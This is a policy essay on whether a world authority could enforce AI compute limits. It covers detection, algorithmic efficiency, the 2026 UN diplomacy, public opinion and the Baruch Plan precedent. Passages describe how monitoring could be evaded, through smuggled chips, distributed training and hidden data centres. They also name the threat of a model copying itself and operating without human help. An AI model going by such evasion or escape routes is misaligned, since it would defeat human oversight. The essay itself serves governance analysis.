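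Satellites are good at finding data centres that draw about 10 megawatts or more, the power that 10,000 H100s need. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. At 40% of full speed, those 100 chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months, so satellites alone could not enforce the limit.

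A world government could gain access to sites more easily than states can. States can photograph one another from space without permission, but they need consent to fly over a site, read its electricity meter or walk in. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that such access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. States could also grant such access by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for some nuclear sites. A world government that merged the national intelligence services would also lose one of the six layers.

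### Why a compute limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, it will be 10^26 / *f*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

Many forecasts have assumed that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a halving time of 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year.

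| Fall each year | Compute needed after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Threefold | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10^22 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^21 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^17 |

A project that now needs 10^26 FLOP would occupy a large data centre, with about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 100 days. If the compute required kept falling tenfold each year, the same project would need only 10^21 FLOP within five years, which a single H100 could perform in about a month at that speed. Compute meters inside chips would take longer than five years to develop and spread.

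The one-chip result is an extrapolation that may not hold. Epoch AI's estimate rests on few data points. A tenfold yearly gain would also mean training became about a million times more efficient in the six years between two well-known language models, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though their algorithms are fairly similar. Better training data may explain much of the gain. Another possible explanation, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), is that some inventions save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, developers may have gained efficiency mainly by building bigger systems, and a cap on compute would also slow the efficiency gains that erode it. But the study extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

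Other estimates are worse for enforcement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. Even at the older estimate of a threefold reduction per year, the requirement would fall below the limit in the strictest proposed ban within five years. The authority would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under the rule.

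### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In August 2026, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, described 15 developments that could make advanced AI much harder or even impossible to restrain. They fall into four groups:

- Governments lose track of chips, or developers learn to deceive the monitoring equipment.
- Compute limits stop working because of better algorithms, distributed training, entirely new methods or a failure to restrict research.
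- Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or lets it operate and copy itself without human help.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible because society depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, states refuse inspection, nobody will punish violators, or relations between the great powers change.

Smuggled chips are hard to find because they leave no sales records. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips already smuggled into China would be enough for 66 clusters, each the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. States may also stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

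In distributed training, small groups of chips at separate sites work on one model over the internet, so that no single site looks suspicious. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that this is technically feasible even for the largest models, and that the scale of such projects has been growing about twentyfold a year. It considers them unlikely, however, to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. This is more reassuring about volunteers and small companies than about a state that already owns the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that export controls would remain relevant, presumably because they limit how many chips a country has, wherever it puts them.

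Copying is a more serious problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run a copy. The weights of the largest openly available models, meaning the numbers that make up the trained model, take up only about a terabyte. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because a developer who has destroyed every copy cannot prove it to anyone else. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is therefore much easier than controlling the model afterwards.

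To slow the improvement of algorithms, governments would have to restrict research. There are few leading researchers, so governments could conceivably keep track of them and interview them regularly. Researchers could not escape a world government's restrictions by moving to another country. But AI companies are trying to build systems that can do the research themselves, and if they succeed, watching human researchers would achieve little.

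Barnett also rates how hard each development would be to reverse, and considers five almost impossible: better algorithms, new methods, and the training, release or escape of a dangerous model. A world government might solve two of the more reversible problems, states' refusal to accept inspection and their unwillingness to punish violators. But it could not recall every copy of a model or make people forget an algorithm, so a world government founded after these developments might find AI nearly as hard to control as separate states would.

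The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, which would stop progress towards superintelligence. But the paper's immediate recommendations do not require such a halt. They are to track chips, keep chip production concentrated and develop monitoring devices, all of which governments could begin separately.

### Finding out who is responsible

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) explains why detection may not identify a culprit. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of a data centre's electrical equipment, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar hum. The paper also mentions the explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022. Denmark, Germany and Sweden confirmed that the explosions were deliberate, but it was hard to establish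 who had caused them.

The location of a data centre on land shows which country hosts it, but not whether that country's government ran the site, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. To find out, investigators could look up the chips in a registry, follow payments and electricity contracts, and question the staff. This is harder when the chips are in several countries, or when a customer splits a project among cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it.

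States acting together generally punish other states, so they need evidence that a government was responsible. A world government could instead arrest the people who ran the site, whether or not their national government knew about it, and could order banks and cloud companies everywhere to hand over records. A treaty could reduce this advantage by making refusal to cooperate itself a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming the worst when a state obstructs inspectors.

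### Making the violator stop

The mildest measures act on people and companies. A government can require a licence for large training runs and punish violations by withdrawing the licence, imposing fines or prosecuting. Cloud companies can close a customer's account, which they already do for other reasons, but the customer may find another provider in a country with laxer rules. A world government could prevent that by applying the same law everywhere.

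The next measures target the hardware. Export controls can stop new chips from reaching a violator, but the chips it already has continue to work. A built-in off-switch would be faster. In one design, each chip needs a renewable licence and slows to 1% of its normal speed if the licence expires. Ansari judges that off-switches still need research and that many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to approve each shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

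Countries can impose economic sanctions and visa bans on a state that breaks the rules, then sabotage its data centres, and finally use military force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting a forbidden project. A world government would have the legal right to go further than sanctions, but it would need the forces to do so against a well-armed country.

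A world government would also have to compel a cheating state to stop before the cheating succeeded. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. At first, the trailing power would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months.

The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side once the time to respond falls below about 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

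These dates come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism is plausible wherever chip production continues during a pause. A world government would not need each side to find monitoring worthwhile, and it could act on a breach without first assembling a coalition. It could also stop the production of new chips, though a treaty could do that too.

### A hidden data centre in a small state

If a small country secretly hosted a data centre with 20,000 H100s, it would almost certainly have imported them, so a good chip registry might show that they were missing. Without a registry, satellites would probably find the site if nobody had tried to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that investigators cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner actively conceals them.

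Anyone who works at a hidden AI cluster might reveal it. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the run about once every three hours, and much of the upkeep of such a cluster requires people on site. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place partly for this reason. They think a violator would be more likely to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

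Once others had found the site, shutting it down would be fairly easy. A world government could send police to cut the power, and a coalition that included the United States and China could threaten sanctions that a small country could hardly withstand. The world government's main advantage would be in finding the site, because it could search a suspicious building without the host country's consent. That right might not help if the violator needed only 100 chips, because inspectors would not know which of many thousands of buildings to search.

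### Open defiance by a nuclear-armed state

If a nuclear-armed state openly announced a forbidden project, everyone would know about the project and who was running it, so the only problem would be making the state stop. Other countries could stop selling it chips and the machines for making them. This would slow the project, but the state could continue with the chips it had. The immediate effect would be small if the state were the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Off-switches would help only if the state had already accepted chips that others could disable.

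Sabotage might gain some time. Military force would be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed country than against a weaker one. States have bombed the nuclear sites of countries without nuclear weapons, but bombing the data centres of a country that has them could start a nuclear war. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be willing to punish others. That is believable for sanctions, but much less so for punishment that might cost millions of lives.

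A world government's ability to enforce control of AI would depend on whether its members kept their armies. If they did, as in Wendt's version, it would face the same nuclear threat as a coalition of states. If they had all disarmed, as Falk proposed, no member could make that threat, but someone would first have to persuade or force the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, which would probably be harder than getting them to limit AI.

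### A breach by the authority's own laboratory

A world government might run its own AI laboratory, perhaps to study dangerous systems or to prepare defences against them. Its leaders would control the chip registry, the inspectors and the off-switches, so if they secretly ordered the laboratory to exceed the limit that applied to everyone else, they could withhold the records that would expose them. The laboratory could also copy a model's weights from secure machines much more easily than an outsider could.

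A world government would lack two checks that exist among separate states, which have reasons to expose each other's breaches and can shelter whistleblowers from abroad. Its employees would have nowhere to flee, so they would need courts and a press that its leaders did not control. Using an AI system to enforce the rules would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to check that the system followed them.

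Baker and colleagues recognise that verification can concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to very large uses of compute, protecting confidential data, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Chips could also be designed not to start a large training run until several independent bodies had signed a digital authorisation, much as some nuclear procedures require two people to agree. If some of those bodies were outside the leaders' control, they could block a secret order, though nobody has yet built a prototype of this system.

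## Why states refuse, and what their citizens say

A world authority could search buildings or arrest the people behind a forbidden project only if states had given it that power. No country that leads in AI has offered to grant it. Their governments have reasons to refuse that would make sense even to leaders who took the danger seriously. Some of those reasons would weaken if the danger became obvious to everyone, for example after an AI system had killed many people, but others would remain and a few might grow stronger.

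### Fear that others would cheat

A government that stops its own AI projects loses out if a rival secretly continues. Whether it should stop anyway depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of two states, where higher numbers are better.

| What happens | If it sees little danger | If it sees great danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
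| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A state that sees little danger does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both states reason this way, both race and each gets a payoff of 1, although each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A state that sees great danger would rather hold back, provided its rival does too. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is more than one half.

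A government that sees the danger therefore isn't tempted to cheat, but it still fears being cheated unless it believes the other government sees the danger too. Inspections would reduce that fear, and an authority that could compel both states would reduce it more.

### Promises that a stronger state need not keep

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon described a commitment problem that inspections cannot solve. Two states may both prefer a bargain to a war and still fail to reach one, because one of them is growing stronger and cannot bind itself to honour the bargain later.

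Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take everything. The leading state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost each side 10 a year. On average, fighting would bring the leader 50 a year and the other state 30, so both would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35.

But the leader is about to finish an AI project that will raise its chance of winning to 90%. After that, the weaker state could expect to gain nothing from a war, because its 10% chance of winning would only offset the cost of fighting, and the leader could keep all the benefits. Even if the leader gave up the whole 100 in the first year, the weaker state would get only 100 over the decade, while it could expect 300 from attacking immediately. It therefore has a reason to attack, although both states would have preferred the 65–35 split to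 war.

A world authority could hold the leader to its promise, but the leader would have to hand over its advantage first, and the members would then face the same problem with the authority. It might promise to control only AI, respect its courts and hold elections, but once it was stronger than all its members together, they could not make it keep those promises. If they kept enough weapons to resist it, they could also resist its rules on AI.

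Clearer evidence of danger would do little to solve this problem. It might make the problem worse if it came from an AI system so powerful that everyone could see how much its owner stood to gain. The best time for a bargain is before anyone has a large lead, but that is also when the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest.

### Who would control the authority

A government would also worry about who would run the authority. The Soviet Union had this worry about the atomic energy plan it refused in 1946, because it expected an American majority.

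The distribution of AI compute makes it harder to agree on how to allot votes. The United States has most of the world's AI compute but about 4% of its people, while China has about 17% of the people. If a world parliament allotted seats by population, the United States would have about one seat in 25. If it allotted them by compute instead, the United States would control the authority, and China would have little reason to join. Giving each of them a veto would reassure both, but the authority could then never act against either.

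This fear would probably grow as AI became more powerful and dangerous, because a state would gain more by capturing the authority that decided who could use it. A democracy might also fear that a majority of the world's governments would use the authority to censor AI systems or monitor dissidents.

### Gains that favour a rival

States sometimes reject an agreement that would benefit them because it would benefit a rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *U* is the value of a deal to a state, *V* is its gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much the state cares about the difference between the two gains.

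Suppose a deal on AI gave one state a gain of 4 and its rival a gain of 6. The deal would be worth 4 − 2*k* to the first state, where *k* is the weight it puts on the gap between their gains, and it would refuse if *k* were above 2. If the deal also prevented a catastrophe that meant a loss of 46 for each state, the gains would be 50 and 52, and the first state would refuse only if *k* were above 25. Relative gains should therefore matter less to the decision as the shared danger grows.

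Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, showed that the concern also matters less when many states take part, because a loss to one rival is then a smaller part of a state's overall position. AI is close to the two-state case, where the concern matters most.

### Keeping a lead, and being kept behind

A state that leads in AI may refuse international control because it wants to stay ahead. Its government can argue that its own country can be trusted to get the most powerful technology first. If the main danger is that people will misuse AI, this argument becomes stronger as the danger becomes clearer. But a lead offers no protection against AI that nobody can control, so a government that understood this to be the main danger would have less reason to keep its lead.

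Weaker states, by contrast, worry that a ban could make them permanently inferior under rules they had helped to pass. If it came into force today, the United States and China would have most of the chips, trained models and experts.

Many states already feel excluded from international efforts to govern AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body that examined some of the most prominent efforts and found that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 were party to all of them, while more than a hundred countries were party to none. Chesterman, who worked on that body's report, adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits.

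A disaster would give these states more reason to want limits, since they would suffer from it without having built the technology, but an unequal bargain would still be unfair. Access to safe AI systems or a share of their income might make the limits acceptable, though the leading states would have to keep paying for this.

### Constitutions

Constitutions limit how much power a government may give away. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court refused to let an international agreement override the Bill of Rights. Germany's constitution lets parliament transfer powers to international bodies, but in 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled that joining a European federal state would require a decision by the German people. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 so that the state need not carry out international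 bodies' decisions that conflict with the constitution.

A general world government would require many countries to amend or replace their constitutions. A world authority for AI alone would need fewer powers, but probably still more than legislatures have been willing to grant. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. An AI authority would lose its main advantage over a treaty if its members could turn inspectors away on those grounds.

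Frightened legislators can change a constitution quickly, so constitutional limits would be a weaker obstacle if the danger were plain. But these limits protect citizens, because they also slow down leaders who want to transfer power for bad reasons.

### Companies

Chesterman suggests that the most important division in AI may be between governments and companies. In 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Governments outside the European Union have been wary of regulating AI because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving companies abroad.

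A world authority would remove that last fear, since there would be no unregulated country to move to. Companies could still lobby against creating it, but they do not all want the same thing. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for slower development, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

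The US government can also resist companies that ask for restraint. President Donald Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" after Amodei's essay appeared, and the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Companies do influence governments, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. A disaster would probably turn the public against the companies, unless the economy had become so dependent on them that politicians were afraid to act.

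### The United Nations in September 2026

Many of these reasons came up at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The day before the speeches began, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint declaration led by Finland and Norway. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

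The signatories also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. They did not ask for it to have the power to compel anyone. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first to sign.

In his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading countries to share information on safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He also called for "responsible pacing" of AI and a multilateral framework, with independent oversight, for managing its risks. He pointed out that Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared existential danger. But Washington had slashed the UN's funding,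 and China's president, Xi Jinping, was among the leaders who stayed away.

Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he compared people warning about AI to those who had warned about global warming, which he has repeatedly called a hoax. He argued that whoever masters the technology first wins, and said he would not "stifle growth", though he conceded that "we have to be careful".

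A serious accident might change Trump's mind if his only objection were that the danger is imaginary, but he also believes that the winner takes all, and that belief is harder to change. He did not raise verification in these remarks, so better ways of detecting hidden chips would not answer his objections.

President Emmanuel Macron of France objected to domination by the United States and China. He complained that most countries have no voice in a debate that should not be left to those two powers and a handful of companies (Global Issues, *Choose international order over ‘law of the jungle’, urges Macron*, 2026). He proposed a "third way", in which countries that refuse to be vassals of either power would pool their money and compute to build an open-source frontier model that any of them could use (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026).

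In Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Macron also says that the race to develop frontier AI is already under way and that France intends to take part. His plan would reduce the inequality that weaker states fear and help the partners audit other people's models. But it could also make AI harder to control, because it would add another competitor to the race, and no authority could recall a frontier model once anyone could download it.

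On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council at a session France organised. In Aguirre's summary, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. States could grant all of these requests without creating an authority above themselves.

Some of the same people took part in a follow-up in Paris on 9 November, where nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to having ways to shut down models under their control. Two permanent members of the Security Council, France and the United Kingdom, signed, but the United States and China did not.

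The Paris signatories left authority with states. Companies are to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and the governments will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. Britain's later proposal for a Manchester Compact also relies on agreement among governments. Trump was therefore rejecting a world government that hardly anyone at the UN had proposed, although the other governments do want more global governance than he does.

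### What China has asked for

China did not back the September declaration either, though its government sounds friendlier to international rules than Trump's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

The 2023 document also contains most of the reasons for refusing a stronger authority. It calls for respect for national sovereignty and for every country's equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, along with technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. These objections are obviously aimed at American restrictions on chip exports.

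A world authority that enforced limits through chips would have to withhold them from violators, and the Chinese government already regards withholding chips as an abuse. It might accept the practice from a body in which it had an equal say, but its stated position does not commit it to accepting an order it disagreed with. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of that position is principle and how much reflects the interests of a country that is behind. Trump was due to discuss AI with Xi a few days after the speeches, so both governments were at least willing to bargain directly.

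### What citizens say

Both supporters and opponents of world government have often assumed that the public would never accept one. Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested this in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* with a survey experiment on more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together contain 54% of the world's population. They ran a small American pilot in 2017, then surveyed Britain in 2018, six countries in 2019 and ten more in 2021.

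The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one version of the proposal. The basic version mentioned a world government without describing it. Another described a democratic one, in which people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections or other forms of participation. In a third, the world government would have "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, poverty and peace, and national governments would handle everything else. In 2021, some people instead read about a world government that would deal with issues like the coronavirus pandemic. Other versions combined democracy with one of these purposes.

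People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option. Each person read a randomly assigned version, so the differences between groups show the effect of the wording.

| Version of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
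| For global issues | 66% | 69% |
| For the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and for global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and for the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

China and India contain two thirds of the people in the 17 countries, so the right-hand column mostly reflects opinion in those two. The middle column is a better guide to how widespread support is. Adding a one-sentence description of the world government raised support by 16 to 24 percentage points, which means many people are reacting to what they imagine a world government would be like.

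The next table shows support by country for a democratic world government limited to global issues. Some figures are sums of rounded percentages and may be off by a percentage point.

| Level of support | Countries |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | Egypt 82%, India 80%, Indonesia 80%, Kenya 79%, Colombia 77%, South Korea 76%, Hungary 75% |
| 60% to 74% | Turkey 72%, China 71%, Spain 70%, Australia 68%, Canada 67%, France 67%, United Kingdom 64% |
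| Below 60% | Argentina 58%, Russia 56%, United States 45% |

The United States was the only country where a majority opposed every version. Opposition there ranged from 55% for the version in the table to 70% for a world government without any description. Nearly a third of the Americans in the sample did not answer the question, compared with 1% or fewer in almost every other country. (The exception was the United Kingdom, where the polling company offered a "don't know" option.)

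Ghassim and Pauli found that support for a world government was generally higher in more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful countries. Their explanations match the obstacles governments face. People in rich countries may fear having to share their wealth, and people in powerful ones may fear losing their status. People in unfree countries may hope that a world government would give them rights their own government denies them.

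These explanations are plausible, but 17 countries are too few to separate the causes, because rich countries also tend to be free. Power cannot fully explain the differences in support either. China scores higher than the United States on the power index Ghassim and Pauli used, yet 71% of Chinese respondents supported the proposal.

In a newer poll, YouGov asked people in 15 countries more directly about binding world law. The 2023 survey, done for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, described a world parliament with seats based on population that could pass legally binding laws under certain circumstances. Bummel's *International Poll* reports that, on average, 60% supported the idea and 22% opposed it.

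Support was highest in Kenya (81%) and India (78%), and lower in Germany (56%) and France (53%). The United Kingdom was almost evenly divided, with 41% in favour and 37% against. Support was again lowest in the United States, the only country where opponents (42%) outnumbered supporters (38%). Bummel belongs to a group that campaigns for a UN parliament, but the poll's ranking of countries is much the same as the academic study's.

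Neither survey covered AI, but the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about it in a survey published in 2025. Roughly three quarters expected international law to play a part in regulating AI, which could mean anything from a modest treaty to a world authority.

### From a survey answer to ratification

Governments cannot honestly claim that voters everywhere would reject a world government. But saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing, and none of the questions mentioned world taxes, foreign inspectors or the possibility of losing an important vote. In France, early polls showed a clear majority for the proposed European constitution, but after months of campaigning, 55% of voters rejected it in the 2005 referendum.

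A legislature can reject a treaty that most citizens support. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although large majorities of Americans supported it in polls. A treaty creating a world authority would start with much less American support and would need 67 Senate votes if every senator took part. Chinese citizens have no vote that could make their government ratify a treaty. Both countries would have to ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, which requires ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

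Public support is also weakest in the United States, where control of AI most needs it. If every other country in the survey joined a world authority, it would govern most of the people surveyed but only a small part of the world's AI compute. Ghassim and Pauli note that other surveys have found American majorities for a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems, so some of the opposition may be to the words "world government". Different wording might therefore help somewhat, though an American politician who opposed the treaty would certainly call it a world government.

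The pandemic offers little support for the idea that a disaster would change opinion more than careful wording does. In the ten countries surveyed in 2021, during the pandemic, 72% of people supported a democratic world government to deal with issues like the pandemic. In the same countries, about 74% supported one to deal with climate change, poverty and peace.

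## International control of nuclear weapons as a precedent

In 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the United States offered to give up its own and let an international authority take over the plants that made them. The offer was probably the closest a leading power has come to accepting the kind of control that governments now refuse for AI. The plan failed, and over the next 25 years states built a weaker system of treaties and inspections.

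### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the task to five consultants. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

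In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues unanimously rejected the obvious idea of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. A country needs much the same mines and plants for nuclear power as for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own could not recognise a factory using an unfamiliar method. Above all, the group thought that if rival countries each ran plants suitable for making bombs, no police system could withstand their fear of each other.

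The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. States could operate safer facilities under licence. The Authority's monopoly would make inspection much simpler, because a uranium mine run by anyone else would break the rules whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could respond. It would have been a world authority for a single subject, although the consultants did not say how it would punish a state that defied it.

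The plan relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible.

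### Controls first or disarmament first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch added the punishments that the consultants had left out. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said no veto should protect them. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

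Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons at once. A newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, gives his deadlines. The two governments wanted almost opposite sequences:

| Step | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on a charter for the Authority, with penalties that nobody can veto | Sign a treaty banning atomic weapons |
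| 2 | Survey the world's uranium and bring it under the Authority's control | Destroy all existing bombs within three months |
| 3 | Put dangerous plants under the Authority | Pass national laws within six months to punish violators |
| 4 | Once controls work, stop making bombs and dispose of those that exist | Set up international controls, subject to the veto |

Either sequence would have left one side exposed halfway through. The American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and research while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviets' only two bargaining assets were their secret research and their secret uranium, and that the plan asked them to reveal both at the start. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet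 Union was building its own. Neither government could trust the other to complete the later steps after benefiting from the earlier ones, which is the commitment problem that Fearon later described.

On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported the vote as a triumph for the American plan. But the proposal had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and years of further talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

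### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from his files showing that he accepted special inspection bodies in principle in November 1946. But he may only have wanted to look reasonable while denying the Americans any political gain from their nuclear monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

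Many American officials were also half-hearted about international control. They thought the bomb strengthened their position in diplomacy and offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, guessed that the Soviets would need 20 years to catch up, but they needed only four.

Even if both governments had been sincere, they would have faced another obstacle, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. This trade-off between verification and military secrecy may be milder for AI, because satellites can already find the largest data centres, and a device that measures computing work need not reveal much else about a country.

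Baruch made agreement harder by insisting on abolishing the veto. His critics, including Acheson, argued that the veto hardly mattered, since the other powers could still go to war with a great power that broke the treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, but doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides.

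The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that a proposal that normally sounds naive can become official policy when a new technology is shocking enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. But support for the proposal may be shallow. Baruch's team wanted international control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, and Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him.

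Violent solutions can gain support too. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell favoured threatening it with war. The United States held back partly because the public was tired of war, and partly because it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where the Soviet sites were.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single episode, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The reasoning of the people involved is therefore better evidence than the fact that they failed.

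### The bargain that states accepted

In 1947 the Soviet Union made another proposal, which the other powers rejected. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that it was very similar to the treaty states eventually adopted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. That treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), followed in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

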